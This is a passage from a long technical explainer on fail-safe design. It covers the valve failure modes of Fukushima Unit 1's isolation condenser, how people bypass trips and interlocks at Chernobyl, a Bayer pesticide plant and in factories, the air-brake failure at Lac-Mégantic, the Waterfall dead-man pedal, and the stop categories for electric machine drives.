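| C | Allowed | Yes | No | Pressure, springs or weight | Pressurized water tank behind a check valve, which opens when reactor pressure drops |
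| D | Allowed | Yes | Yes | Batteries, compressed gas or raised water | Control rods that fall after a trip signal |

A Category D system must also draw its energy from a store rather than a running generator. The valves that start the system may move only once, and it must not depend on an operator to start it.

The categories describe how a system works, not how reliable it is. Some of the experts who drafted them hesitated to call check valves passive because they doubted the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to classify each device by its operating principle instead, and warned that a system in a lower category is not necessarily a worse choice.

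### What must happen after a blackout

Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurized water reactor that operates in China and the United States, uses passive systems for all its main safety functions. After a blackout, water from the core circulates naturally through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment building. As with the scram valves in a boiling water reactor, compressed air holds the exchanger's outlet valves closed, so they open if air or control power is lost.

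The water in the tank eventually boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, while water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and cools the steel. Two of the roof tank's three drain lines have valves that open on loss of power, and the third has a motor-operated valve that needs a battery.

More valves have to work after a coolant leak, because the plant must lower the reactor's pressure until water can flow in by gravity. Battery-powered motors open the first three stages of depressurization valves. The fourth stage uses explosive valves, in which a small charge breaks open a sealed pipe that cannot be closed again. Other explosive valves let in water from the large tank and, later, water that has collected at the bottom of the containment.

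These valves stay shut without power because opening them unnecessarily would cause a serious loss of coolant. But the batteries that operate them last only about a day, so if the battery chargers have had no power for most of that time, the protection system starts to depressurize the reactor while the batteries can still operate the valves.

GE Hitachi's ESBWR, a large boiling water reactor, divides the work similarly. The NRC certified the design in 2014, but nobody has built one.

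| Action | AP1000 | ESBWR |
|---|---|---|
| Start removing heat from the core | Follows from loss of power | Follows from loss of power, through one of two parallel valves in each loop |
| Depressurize the reactor | Needs batteries | Needs batteries |
| Let in water by gravity after a leak | Needs current to fire explosive valves | Needs current to fire explosive valves |
| Cool the containment | Two of three drain lines open on loss of power | Steam flows to condensers without any valve having to open |
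| Refill the cooling water | Staff must do this after about three days | Staff must do this after about three days |

In both designs, a total loss of power starts the cooling without opening a hole in the coolant circuit. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi also had a passive cooling system, but a loss of power could shut it off.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Unit 1

Unit 1's isolation condenser had two loops, A and B, which condensed the reactor's steam in tanks of water, as the BWRX-300's cooling loops do. According to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), the loops were meant to run for about eight hours without alternating current or extra water. Japanese regulators had required only 30 minutes.

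The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment vessel, so a break outside the vessel could release radioactive steam and drain coolant from the reactor. Each loop had four motor-operated valves to isolate a break. Valves 1 and 2 were on the steam supply pipe, and valves 3 and 4 were on the return pipe. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment vessel and ran on alternating current (AC). Valves 2 and 3 were outside and ran on direct current (DC), which batteries could supply.

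Normally only valve 3 was closed. Opening it started the loop, so the condenser could start on battery power alone. But all four valves had to be open for the loop to keep working.

### How a power failure imitated a broken pipe

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), described how the isolation logic worked. Sensors compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in each pipe. Fluid flowing around a bend presses harder on the outer side, and the difference grows as the flow increases. A very large difference therefore indicated a broken pipe.

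A steady direct current ran through the detection circuit while the flow was normal. If the flow rose too high, a switch interrupted the current, and a separate control circuit sent closing signals to all four valves in that loop. A power failure in the detection circuit had the same effect, even though the pipe was intact. A power failure in the control circuit would have sent closing signals to all eight valves in both loops.

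At Unit 1, losing power could produce the signal to close a motor-operated valve, on the same de-energize-to-trip principle that drops control rods. But the valve needed power to close and would stay where it was without it, whereas a control rod falls by itself when the current stops.

The order in which the supplies failed therefore determined where each valve stopped. If the detection circuit lost its direct current while a valve's motor still had power, the valve closed. If the motor lost power first, the valve stayed open. The DC valves took up to 15 seconds to close fully and the AC valves up to 20 seconds, and a valve stayed partly open if its motor lost power during that time.

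The direct current came through several panels, which helps explain how a DC valve could close after a "loss of DC power". One panel fed the detection circuit, another the control circuit, and a third the motors of the outside valves. The detection and motor panels were in the basement of the control building, where workers later found 30 to 40 centimeters of water. The control panel was one floor higher and stayed dry. If the water disabled the detection panel first, the other two could have closed valves 2A and 2B before the motor panel failed.

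A commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, had argued that AC valves could not close after a loss of direct current, because a charger could supply direct current as long as alternating current was available. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replied that the charger fed the same DC panels as the batteries, so it could not help once a panel had flooded. This answers the commission's objection in principle, but no record shows exactly when each panel failed.

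The last data from the plant's recorder are from 15:36:59, as the tsunami was flooding the site. One of the two emergency AC supplies, which powered valves 1B and 4B, had already failed. Those valves had probably not yet received a closing signal, so they most likely stayed open. The other supply, which powered valves 1A and 4A, was still working.

| Valve | Pipe and location | Motor supply | Just before the flood | After the power failed |
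|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supply, inside | AC | Open | Unknown |
| 2A | Supply, outside | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3A | Return, outside | DC | Closed by operators | Closed |
| 4A | Return, inside | AC | Open | Unknown |
| 1B | Supply, inside | AC | Open | Probably open |
| 2B | Supply, outside | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3B | Return, outside | DC | Closed by operators | Closed |
| 4B | Return, inside | AC | Open | Probably open |

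### What the operators did and believed

Operators, as well as the isolation logic, stopped the condenser. After the earthquake at 14:46, both loops started automatically at 14:52 and cooled the reactor quickly. Operators stopped them at 15:03. TEPCO, the plant's owner, said they did this to keep the reactor from cooling faster than 55 °C an hour, the limit in the operating manual. Several operators told the Diet commission that they were checking for a leak because pressure was falling rapidly.

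The operators left loop B off and used loop A to control the pressure, opening valve 3A three times for about two minutes each time. They closed it for the last time at 15:34, so both loops were already off when the tsunami disabled the plant's power supplies about three minutes later.

The control room then lost its valve position lamps. At 18:18 some of them came back on and showed valves 2A and 3A closed. An operator opened both, but closed 3A again at 18:25 because he could not confirm that the condenser was working. He reopened 3A at 21:30.

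Staff in the site's emergency building believed throughout the evening that the condenser was cooling the reactor. According to the Science Council of Japan, the site director did not realize that it wasn't working until about 23:50, more than eight hours after the tsunami. This delayed preparations to inject water with a fire engine.

An earlier pressure reading had also suggested that the condenser wasn't working properly. At 20:07 the reactor's pressure was about 7 megapascals, high enough for the Nuclear Regulation Authority to conclude that safety valves had been repeatedly releasing steam. A properly working condenser should have brought the pressure down, as it had before the tsunami. The mechanical pressure gauges in the reactor building needed no electricity, but someone had to go in to read them, and by 21:51 the radiation there was too high for anyone to enter.

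Training had not prepared the staff for this. TEPCO told the Science Council's working group that operators had practiced opening and closing the valves one at a time, without letting steam into the condenser. Staff therefore could not learn from these tests what the steam vented from the building by a working condenser looks like. TEPCO had no manual or training for losing all AC and DC power.

### How far the condenser worked

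The government's Investigation Committee concluded in *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* that the isolation logic had fully or almost fully closed all the valves that were still open when the tsunami arrived. The committee thought 1A and 4A were open too little for loop A to cool the reactor properly, even after the operator opened the other two valves. The recorder data weaken this conclusion for loop B, because 1B and 4B had probably lost their motor power before any signal could close them.

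The Diet commission blamed hydrogen for the failure of loop A. Overheated fuel tubes react with steam to produce hydrogen, which could have filled the condenser's narrow tubes and stopped the circulation. In one analysis, core damage began at about 18:00, so hydrogen could have reached the condenser before the operator opened the valves at 18:18. The Nuclear Regulation Authority accepted that hydrogen might have blocked the heat transfer, but did not determine the positions of valves 1A and 4A.

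The water levels in the tanks are among the few pieces of physical evidence. Both tanks were about 80 percent full before the accident, and nobody added water afterwards. While the condenser was running before the tsunami, the level in tank A fell by only 0.8 percentage points, because most of the heat went into heating the water to its boiling point. In October 2011, TEPCO found tank A at 65 percent and tank B at 85 percent.

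Tank A had therefore lost about 14 percentage points since the blackout, or nearly a fifth of its water. Tank B's gauge read about 5 points higher than expected. If tank A's gauge had the same error, its true level was about 60 percent and it had lost nearly a quarter of its water. Loop A most likely removed some heat after the blackout, which would mean that valves 1A and 4A were at least partly open at some point. But the later hydrogen explosion could have disturbed the gauges, and the levels do not show when the water boiled away. The levels also fit either explanation for the poor cooling, because nearly closed valves or trapped hydrogen could have weakened the flow without stopping it at once.

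Loop B may have been the better opportunity. With valves 1B and 4B open, staff needed to open only the two DC-powered valves outside the containment vessel. The Science Council's working group thought staff might have done this with a portable battery. They would have had to act before the core was badly damaged and radiation made the building inaccessible.

### Choosing a failure position

Unit 1's valves had to be closed to contain a leak but open to cool the core. In a blackout with no broken pipe, cooling required open valves, but the isolation logic was designed to close them.

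The original choice is easier to understand given the assumption that a blackout would last no more than half an hour. A reactor could survive a short interruption in cooling, but a broken pipe left open could keep releasing steam. The choice became dangerous once a blackout could last long enough for the water to fall to the top of the fuel.

A designer can make a valve fail open, fail closed or fail as-is, which means that it stays where it was.

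| Failure position | Main advantage | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Starts or continues cooling | Cannot contain a leak, and may cool the reactor when nobody wants it to | AP1000 heat exchanger outlet |
| Fail-closed | Contains a leak | Stops cooling | Air-operated containment isolation valves on many pipes |
| Fail-as-is | Avoids an unwanted change | Result depends on the valve's position when power fails | Valves of the steam-driven cooling system at Fukushima Units 2 to 6 |

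Fail-as-is worked well at Unit 2, partly by luck. Its steam-driven pump had stopped automatically at 15:28 because the reactor's water level was high. An operator restarted it at 15:39, and the unit lost power two minutes later. The valves stayed open, and the pump ran for about 70 hours. If the power had failed three minutes earlier, the valves would have stayed closed and the pump would have stayed off.

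The Science Council's working group suggested that a condenser with fail-as-is valves at Unit 1 would have kept running after the tsunami and delayed the meltdown by about eight hours. But in the group's own timeline, operators had closed valves 3A and 3B before the power failed, so fail-as-is valves would have left both loops off. They would still have kept 1A and 4A fully open, so loop A might have worked much better when the operator opened 3A at 18:18. To start the condenser without any power, valve 3 would have had to fail open, which requires a spring or compressed gas in place of an ordinary motor.

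Adding valves does not remove the conflict. Suppose that each valve independently has a 1 percent chance of failing to close when it should, and a 1 percent chance of being closed when it should be open. With one valve in each of a loop's two pipes, the chance of failing to isolate a break in a given pipe is 1 percent, and the chance of losing cooling is:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0%

A second valve in each pipe reduces the chance of failed isolation to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But any one of the four valves can now block the loop:

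1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The extra valves make isolation 100 times more reliable, but they also nearly double the chance of losing cooling. That chance is even higher if a single false signal can close all four valves, as at Unit 1.

One solution is to use separate valves for starting the cooling and for isolating a broken pipe. The ESBWR's isolation valves normally stay open and fail as-is. Each cooling loop starts when either of two parallel valves opens, and one of the two fails open. A power failure therefore starts the cooling, while the isolation valves close only if there is a signal and enough power to move them. The disadvantage is that a pipe break during a complete loss of power might go unisolated.

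Better signals can also help distinguish a broken pipe from a power failure. Unit 1's detection circuit could not do this because it had only two states, current or no current. The plant's reactor pressure transmitters used a range of 4 to 20 milliamperes, according to the Investigation Committee. Since even the lowest valid reading produces 4 milliamperes, zero current indicates a fault in the instrument or its supply. Isolation logic could use the same method to identify a power failure. Designers would still have to decide what the valves should do if a pipe broke while the sensors had no power.

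### Changes since 2011

Most changes at existing plants have given staff more ways to supply power and move valves, without changing the valves' failure positions. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to plan a three-stage response to a long blackout. Staff first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally equipment brought from off site. The NRC added these requirements to its permanent rules in 2019.

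Japan's new safety rules, which took effect in July 2013, require plant batteries to last 24 hours, with staff allowed to disconnect unneeded equipment after eight hours. Plants must also have portable power supplies, and boiling water reactors must have a way to start their steam-driven cooling by hand if the batteries fail.

Some of these ideas were available before the accident. In 2006 and 2008, the NRC had presented Japan's nuclear safety agency with its plans for coping with a terrorist attack, including a complete blackout, but the agency did not pass them on to the power companies. The Science Council's working group thought that such preparations might have let operators reopen the condenser's valves by hand.

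That would have worked only for the valves outside the containment vessel. Nobody could have reached 1A and 4A to turn them by hand during the accident. Loop A could have recovered fully only if those two valves were still open or if staff could restore AC power to their motors.

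## How people bypass trips and interlocks

At Fukushima Unit 1, a power failure could close valves that the cooling system needed open. People also disable safety equipment deliberately, often for good reasons. When they do this to a trip or an interlock, it is called a bypass. An interlock is a control that blocks an action until conditions are safe.

Technicians bypass a channel while they test or repair it, so that one stray signal from another channel does not shut the reactor down. Startup can also require a bypass. Westinghouse plants have a trip that limits power during startup, and operators must block it to continue to full power. The trip turns back on automatically when power falls below about 10 percent.

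A closed valve can also count as a bypass. Many pressurized water reactors have tanks that inject water after a coolant leak. The NRC treats the motor-operated valve on each tank's outlet as a bypass because the tank cannot inject water while the valve is shut.

Some bypasses exist only to stop false alarms. On the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the crew routinely set certain gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding the general alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* points out that these detectors still worked and the bridge could see their warnings. But someone had to notice the warning on the panel and sound the general alarm.

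### How a bypass undoes fail-safe design

If a technician connects a jumper wire across one of the contacts in a Westinghouse trip circuit, current keeps reaching the breaker's coil even after the contact opens. Neither a high pressure reading nor a dead power supply will then trip that channel, so faults that would have caused a safe, obvious trip are now dangerous and hidden.

Voting limits the harm from one bypass but not from several. The table starts with two-out-of-four logic and uses the failure probabilities from the earlier voting example, including the 5 percent common-cause share.

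| Channels bypassed | What it takes to trip | Dangerous failures, per million | Spurious trips, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two of four | 50 | 592 |
| One | Two of three | 53 | 298 |
| Two, logic unchanged | Both remaining channels | 1,950 | 100 |
| Two, logic adjusted | Either remaining channel | 51 | 19,900 |
| Three, logic unchanged | Cannot trip automatically | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Bypassing one channel barely raises the chance of a dangerous failure, but bypassing a second makes such a failure nearly 40 times as likely, unless the logic changes so that either remaining channel can trip the reactor.

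In General Electric's "one out of two taken twice" logic, the effect of a bypass also depends on which channels are bypassed. Bypassing A and C, which control the same trip system, blocks an automatic scram even if B and D work. The design in the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* includes interlocks that restrict bypassing several divisions at once.

### What the operators disabled at Chernobyl

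The first international account of the Chernobyl accident, INSAG-1 (1986), relied on Soviet experts who blamed it mainly on operators breaking the rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators had reportedly disabled every control and safety system. The IAEA's 1992 revision, INSAG-7, corrected much of this account, drawing on a Soviet commission that had compared the operators' actions with the plant's written rules.

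Operators could bypass trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and plant procedures allowed this in some circumstances.

| Protection | What the staff did | Rules in force | Effect, according to the later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Shut it off about 11 hours before the test | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had | None |
| Reactor trip when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Allowed, and required at low power | May have delayed the destruction slightly |
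| Reactor trip on low water in the steam drums | Left it at −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | Violation | None; the trip still worked at the lower level |
| Turbine trip on low steam pressure | Lowered the setting | Allowed | None |

The commission disagreed with INSAG-7 on one point in the table. It counted the loss of emergency cooling as a violation, because another procedure required the system to be ready. Both agreed that the loss did not affect the accident.

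The judgment on the two-turbine trip changed the most. INSAG-1 said the trip would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 concluded that it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner, because the control rods could add reactivity as they began to enter the core. Nuclear Engineering International puts the likely delay from disabling the trip at 39 seconds.

There is a stronger case that the water-level setting mattered. When the reactor's power dropped sharply at 00:28, the water fell below −600 mm, so a correctly set trip should have shut the reactor down well before the accident. But the commission suspected that by about 00:30 any trip would have damaged the core, and said that this needed further study. The designers had left operators to switch between the two settings because automatic switching would have turned partial power reductions into complete shutdowns.

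The operators left the trips for high power and a rapid power rise active, but their most serious violation involved a limit that had no trip. The rules required a shutdown if the operating reactivity margin, a measure of how much control-rod absorber remained in the core, fell to the equivalent of 15 rods. The margin was about 8 rods when the test began. The plant's computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and nobody had told the operators that a low margin could make a trip dangerous.

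INSAG-7 still criticized the staff for changing the test procedure on the spot and running the test at 200 MW instead of 700 MW. It also described the long period without emergency cooling as a sign of a poor safety culture, even though the chief engineer had approved the bypass. *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) called the revised account inaccurate as well. As the plant's former deputy chief engineer, Dyatlov had a personal stake in the verdict.

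### A pesticide plant where bypassing became routine

Bypassed interlocks contributed much more directly to an explosion that killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in August 2008. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the practice to a weak heater.

The vessel that exploded used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide that releases heat as it decomposes. In a hot vessel, methomyl broke down as fast as it arrived, but in a cold one it could accumulate and then react all at once. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was circulating and had reached its minimum temperature of about 135 °C.

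Operators said the heater could reach only about 130 °C. During startups, some of them bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the valve 5 to 10 °C below the required temperature, and heat from the reaction raised the temperature the rest of the way. This worked, so they got used to doing it.

On the day of the explosion, the staff were restarting the unit with a new control system. They had not filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the flow interlock bypassed. The feed began at about 4 a.m., and early that evening the liquid was still only 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then climbed until the vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. Investigators estimated that the vessel contained at least 40 percent methomyl, but its pressure-relief system could handle less than 2 percent.

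Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis and the design of the relief system were both based on the assumption that the interlocks would be active, so bypassing them defeated two layers of protection. The hazard analysis team had noticed that operators could make unauthorized changes to the old control system, but did not recommend tighter access controls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the new system also lacked password control, which allowed staff to bypass the interlocks.

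### How often people defeat machine guards

Surveys suggest that bypassing safeguards is common in factories. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about 1,000 safety experts for Germany's accident insurers and analyzed about 200 machines in detail. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) summarize the results in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey by the insurers' research institute.

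| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Permanently defeated | 14% of protective devices | 10% of machines |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% of protective devices | 17.2% of machines |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total does not show that the problem has shrunk. The newer survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 percent, slightly above the 2006 figure for metalworking. Both surveys also rely on experts' estimates, not inspections of a random sample of machines. The newer one recruited participants through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted people already worried about the problem.

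The reasons for tampering are more consistent between the surveys. In 2006, respondents named troubleshooting 423 times and machine set-up 372 times as work that made tampering necessary, compared with 143 times for automatic running. Workers often could not see the process properly with the guard in place, and some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard. Operators also judged the danger to be much lower than inspectors did. Troubleshooting was also the most common reason in the newer survey, named by 63 percent of respondents, followed by set-up and repair, each named by just over half.

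About half the respondents in the newer survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. The accident rate was 36.8 percent in companies that tolerated defeating safeguards and 17.9 percent in those that did not. Some managers may have learned about a defeated guard only because someone got hurt, so the difference doesn't prove that tolerance caused the accidents. More than a fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own employees defeat safeguards, most often during installation and testing.

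EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

### Controls on bypasses

A key or password stops people from casually bypassing a trip. An early revision of the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* specified separate keylock switches for each of the four divisions. After Chernobyl, Soviet plants introduced a two-key system and banned bypassing emergency protection while the reactor is at power. But locks do little if the person with the key approves of the bypass, as Chernobyl's chief engineer did.

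Time limits help when people approve a bypass and then leave it in place. When a channel fails in an AP1000, the NRC lets the reactor keep running only if the staff put that channel into bypass or trip within a set time. At Chernobyl, a time limit on the bypass itself could have led operators to restore emergency cooling during the unplanned hours of half-power operation.

Removing a bypass automatically is a stronger safeguard than relying on someone to remember. American nuclear standards require an operating bypass to end automatically when the conditions that justify it no longer hold. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required plants to indicate bypassed safety systems automatically, so that operators can see what protection they have lost.

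Making terminals hard to reach slows bypassing, but it also slows legitimate repairs. In the German survey, 72 percent of respondents favored "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect tampering. Two-thirds wanted a clear commitment from management.

A bypass can also replace the protection it removes. At EBR-II, the key that bypassed the normal trips also activated a special scram.

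### When a stricter interlock is less safe

It may seem that a stricter interlock must always be safer. But suppose that a strict interlock catches every hazard, and people bypass it for a fraction b of the time. A looser one misses a fraction m of hazards, but nobody bypasses it. If hazards are equally likely at all times, the strict interlock is safer only when:

b < m

If people bypass the strict interlock 10 percent of the time, the looser one can miss almost a tenth of all hazards and still be safer. The strict interlock may do even worse in practice, because people tend to bypass it when the risk is highest. Bayer's operators bypassed theirs during startup, when the vessel was most likely to be cold.

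The original design at Bayer set the minimum operating temperature at 85 °C, but engineers raised it because methomyl did not decompose well enough at that temperature. An active interlock at 85 °C would have blocked the feed on the day of the explosion, which the bypassed interlock at the safer, higher setting could not do. Lowering the limit would still have been a poor solution. A heater that could reach 135 °C would have removed the reason for the bypass.

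The German survey supports the same conclusion, though less directly. About 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance. The survey did not compare the two on the same machines, so other differences may explain part of the gap. A safe operating mode for set-up and troubleshooting lets workers see what they are doing without defeating the guard.

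People are also less tempted to bypass trips and alarms that are rarely false. If the Deepwater Horizon's gas detectors had rarely given false alarms, the crew would have had little reason to silence them.

### Changing the core instead of the wiring

Operators cannot bypass reactivity feedback with a jumper wire. Doppler broadening happens in the fuel itself, so nobody can switch it off from the control room to run a test or avoid a spurious trip. But plants replace fuel regularly, and a change of fuel or core layout can weaken the feedback without anyone regarding it as a bypass.

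The first cores of RBMK reactors contained fixed absorbers. To get more energy from the fuel, engineers removed these absorbers as it aged. The IAEA's 1992 publication includes measurements of how this changed the void coefficient.

| Reactor | With most absorbers in place | With most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22 (211 absorbers) | +5.1 (32 absorbers) |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16 (215 absorbers) | +4.9 (39 absorbers) |
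| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38 (179 absorbers) | +5.3 (40 absorbers) |

Feedback that had slightly opposed a rise in power now strongly reinforced it. Operators could strengthen this effect by withdrawing control rods, because the rods also absorbed neutrons and kept the void coefficient down. Neither change required a key or set off an alarm.

After the accident, engineers raised the fuel's enrichment and put up to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core. The IAEA warned that plants would lose the benefit of the higher enrichment if they used it to run the fuel for longer.

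## Fail-safe brakes and emergency stops in trains and machines

A freight train's brakes work much like a reactor's trip circuit, but with compressed air instead of electric current. Compressors on the locomotives keep a pipe that runs the length of the train at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi), or 6.2 bar. The brakes stay off as long as the pressure holds.

### The automatic air brake

Each car carries its own air reservoir, brake cylinder and control valve. To brake, the engineer lets air out of the brake pipe. When the pipe pressure falls far enough below the reservoir pressure, the valve sends reservoir air to the cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Refilling the pipe releases the brakes. If a hose bursts or the train separates, the pipe empties at once and the cars on both sides of the break apply their brakes fully.

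Locomotives also have an "independent" brake that works the opposite way. Air from the locomotive's main reservoir goes straight into its brake cylinders, so the brake weakens if that air leaks away.

The automatic brake is fail-safe with respect to a burst hose, but not with respect to a slow leak.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer set seven hand brakes, which need no air, released the automatic brakes, and left one locomotive running to supply air to its independent brakes. That locomotive caught fire after the engineer left, and firefighters followed the correct procedure by shutting it down and switching off its electrical breakers. This also stopped the compressor that supplied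 the air.

Pressure in the pipe then fell by about 1 psi a minute. According to a railroad forum thread, *Air bleeding from the system*, a small port in each car's valve lets air pass slowly between the pipe and the reservoir. The two pressures therefore fell together, and the valves never applied the brakes. In one of the board's tests, a car's brakes did not apply even though the pipe lost 80 psi over 75 minutes.

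The locomotives' independent brakes were leaking too. The table converts the board's estimates of braking force to kilonewtons (kN).

| | Force |
|---|---|
| Needed to hold the train on the slope | 653 kN |
| Seven hand brakes | 216 kN |
| Independent brakes at full pressure | 959 kN |
| Independent brakes at 27 psi | 433 kN |

With the independent brakes at 27 psi, they and the hand brakes together supplied 649 kN, just less than the force needed to hold the train. It started to roll at 12:58 a.m., reached 105 km/h and derailed in the center of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Pressure in the brake pipe had fallen to 32 psi by the time the train moved. Below 40 psi, even emptying the pipe suddenly may not trigger an emergency stop.

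The engineer had tested the hand brakes with the independent brakes still on. The independent brakes could hold the train by themselves, so the test would have succeeded with no hand brakes set. A test with the independent brakes released would have revealed the problem. The railway's rules called for at least nine hand brakes, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at 17 to 26, depending on how hard they were tightened. A firmly tightened hand brake on a tank car supplied about 38 kN, so nine would have provided only about half the necessary force.

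Another safeguard could have kept the train from rolling. Locomotives have a device that checks whether the engineer is alert, and cutting its power usually applies the brakes on every car. On this locomotive, the device ran directly from the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters opened the breakers. No rule required locomotives to brake when their breakers were opened, and five of the eight that the board tested did not.

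Electronically controlled brakes apply the emergency brakes when brake pipe pressure falls below 50 psi, so they can turn a slow leak into a definite trip. The NRC's remedy did much the same for a slow loss of scram air in boiling water reactors. At the recorded rate of pressure loss, the brake pipe at Lac-Mégantic would have reached 50 psi about 15 minutes before the train moved.

### Parking brakes that do not depend on air

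Heavy trucks use spring-applied parking brakes, in which a strong spring pushes the brake on and air pressure holds it off. Any loss of air, fast or slow, applies the brake, and the spring can hold it on indefinitely. However, a leak during a journey can make the brake drag. Spring brakes would also complicate work in freight yards, where crews often move cars with no air in their brakes.

North American freight cars generally rely on hand brakes for parking instead. Even fully applied air brakes cannot replace them. Canadian Manufacturing's *Human error led to a runaway train car in Regina, says TSB* reports that a crew left a car with only its emergency air brakes on. The air leaked out, and the car rolled 4.3 kilometers through seven road crossings.

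In 2019 a Canadian Pacific train ran away on a steep slope near Field, British Columbia, after an emergency stop, killing its three crew members. Investigators found brake cylinders leaking air in extreme cold, but the railway disputed that faulty brakes were the cause, according to FreightWaves' *CP refutes faulty brakes as cause of fatal train derailment*. Under a rule introduced afterwards, the crew of such a train would have to climb onto one car after another to set 75 hand brakes.

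The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R22-02* calls for automatic parking brakes on freight cars. These use a mechanical latch that locks the brake piston in place when the pipe loses pressure, so the brake stays applied even if the cylinder leaks. Such a latch could have held the train at Field, but it would probably not have helped at Lac-Mégantic, where the cars' brakes had never come on and there was no braking force to retain. A spring brake could have worked in both cases.

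The Canadian government and railways have not agreed to adopt the latches. Early government tests found a large loss of braking force, which the board blames on an unsuitable test rig. In tests under a freight car in 2024, latches from two manufacturers kept their holding force after the cylinders emptied. The Railway Association of Canada said in February 2026 that there was still too little evidence that railways needed the latches.

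### Dead-man controls and the Waterfall derailment

A dead-man control is a hold-to-run device. The train keeps its power only while the driver holds a pedal or handle in position, and letting go applies the emergency brakes.

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train near Waterfall, in New South Wales, Australia, accelerated at full power into a curve with a 60 km/h limit. It overturned at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. According to Research Data Australia, an official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal pressed.

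The pedal's designers had considered that a driver might collapse onto it, so they gave it a middle position, and either too little or too much pressure would stop the train. But the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, a report on the technical investigation, found that the pedal was much easier to hold than to set. On the trains that investigators measured, a driver had to press with 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but it stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms.

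The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Investigators asked volunteers of similar height and weight to act unconscious in a simulator. With both feet forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs alone could keep the train running. An instructor had reported this problem in 1988. The manufacturer acknowledged in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for drivers over 115 kilograms, but the pedal still had the weakness 12 years later.

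The driver could hold a twist-grip handle instead of the pedal. Either control alone could keep the train running, so a fault in one could defeat the whole system. Requiring both would have made that less likely, but drivers were already reporting strain injuries.

Some drivers deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging a signal flag's stick between it and the desk, as factory workers do with machine guards. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this practice in all 29 cars they sampled, although maintenance workers may have made some of the marks.

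A vigilance device checks for activity instead of steady pressure. If the driver does nothing for a set time, it turns on a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes. Newer versions accept ordinary driving actions as a response and allow less time at high speed. Like pulsed trip logic, a vigilance device needs a signal that keeps changing, so a leg resting on a pedal cannot keep the brakes from applying.

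The Waterfall train had no vigilance device. An expert study concluded that the type already fitted to some other trains in the state would have slowed the train enough to prevent the accident. The ministry warned, however, that a train could get into danger before even a fast device finished its cycle. At 117 km/h, a train covers nearly 2 kilometers in a minute. Vigilance devices therefore supplement dead-man controls rather than replace them.

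### How machines stop

*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) explains the three categories of stop for factory machines and the matching functions in electric drives.

| Stop category | What happens to the motor's power | Drive function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Safe torque off | Preventing an unexpected start while someone clears a jam |
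| 1 | Stays on to brake the machine, then goes off | Safe stop 1 | Stopping an unbalanced sugar centrifuge quickly |
| 2 | Stays on to brake the machine and hold its position | Safe stop 2 | Measuring a part on a machine tool without losing the position |

Safe torque off relies on how an electric drive turns a motor. The drive converts its supply to direct current, which six power transistors switch on and off in a precise pattern. This creates a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. A microprocessor calculates the pattern and sends it to the transistors through optocouplers, which transmit signals as light.

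Safe torque off cuts power to the optocouplers that carry the software's switching pattern to the transistors. Even if the software keeps sending the pattern, the transistors do not receive it, so the motor produces no torque. The function therefore does not depend on the motion software working correctly.

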